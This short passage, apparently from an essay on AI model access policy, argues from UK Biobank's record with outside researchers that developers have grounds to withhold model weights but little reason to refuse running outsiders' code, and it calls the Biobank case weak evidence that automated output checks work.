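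Experience in genetics gives developers a good reason to withhold weights but little reason to refuse to run outsiders' code. Tens of thousands of researchers have used UK Biobank's data, and its worst known failure came from the lack of a control that it had already planned to add. UK Biobank's experience is much weaker evidence that automated output checks work, because its own checking system was not yet finished.
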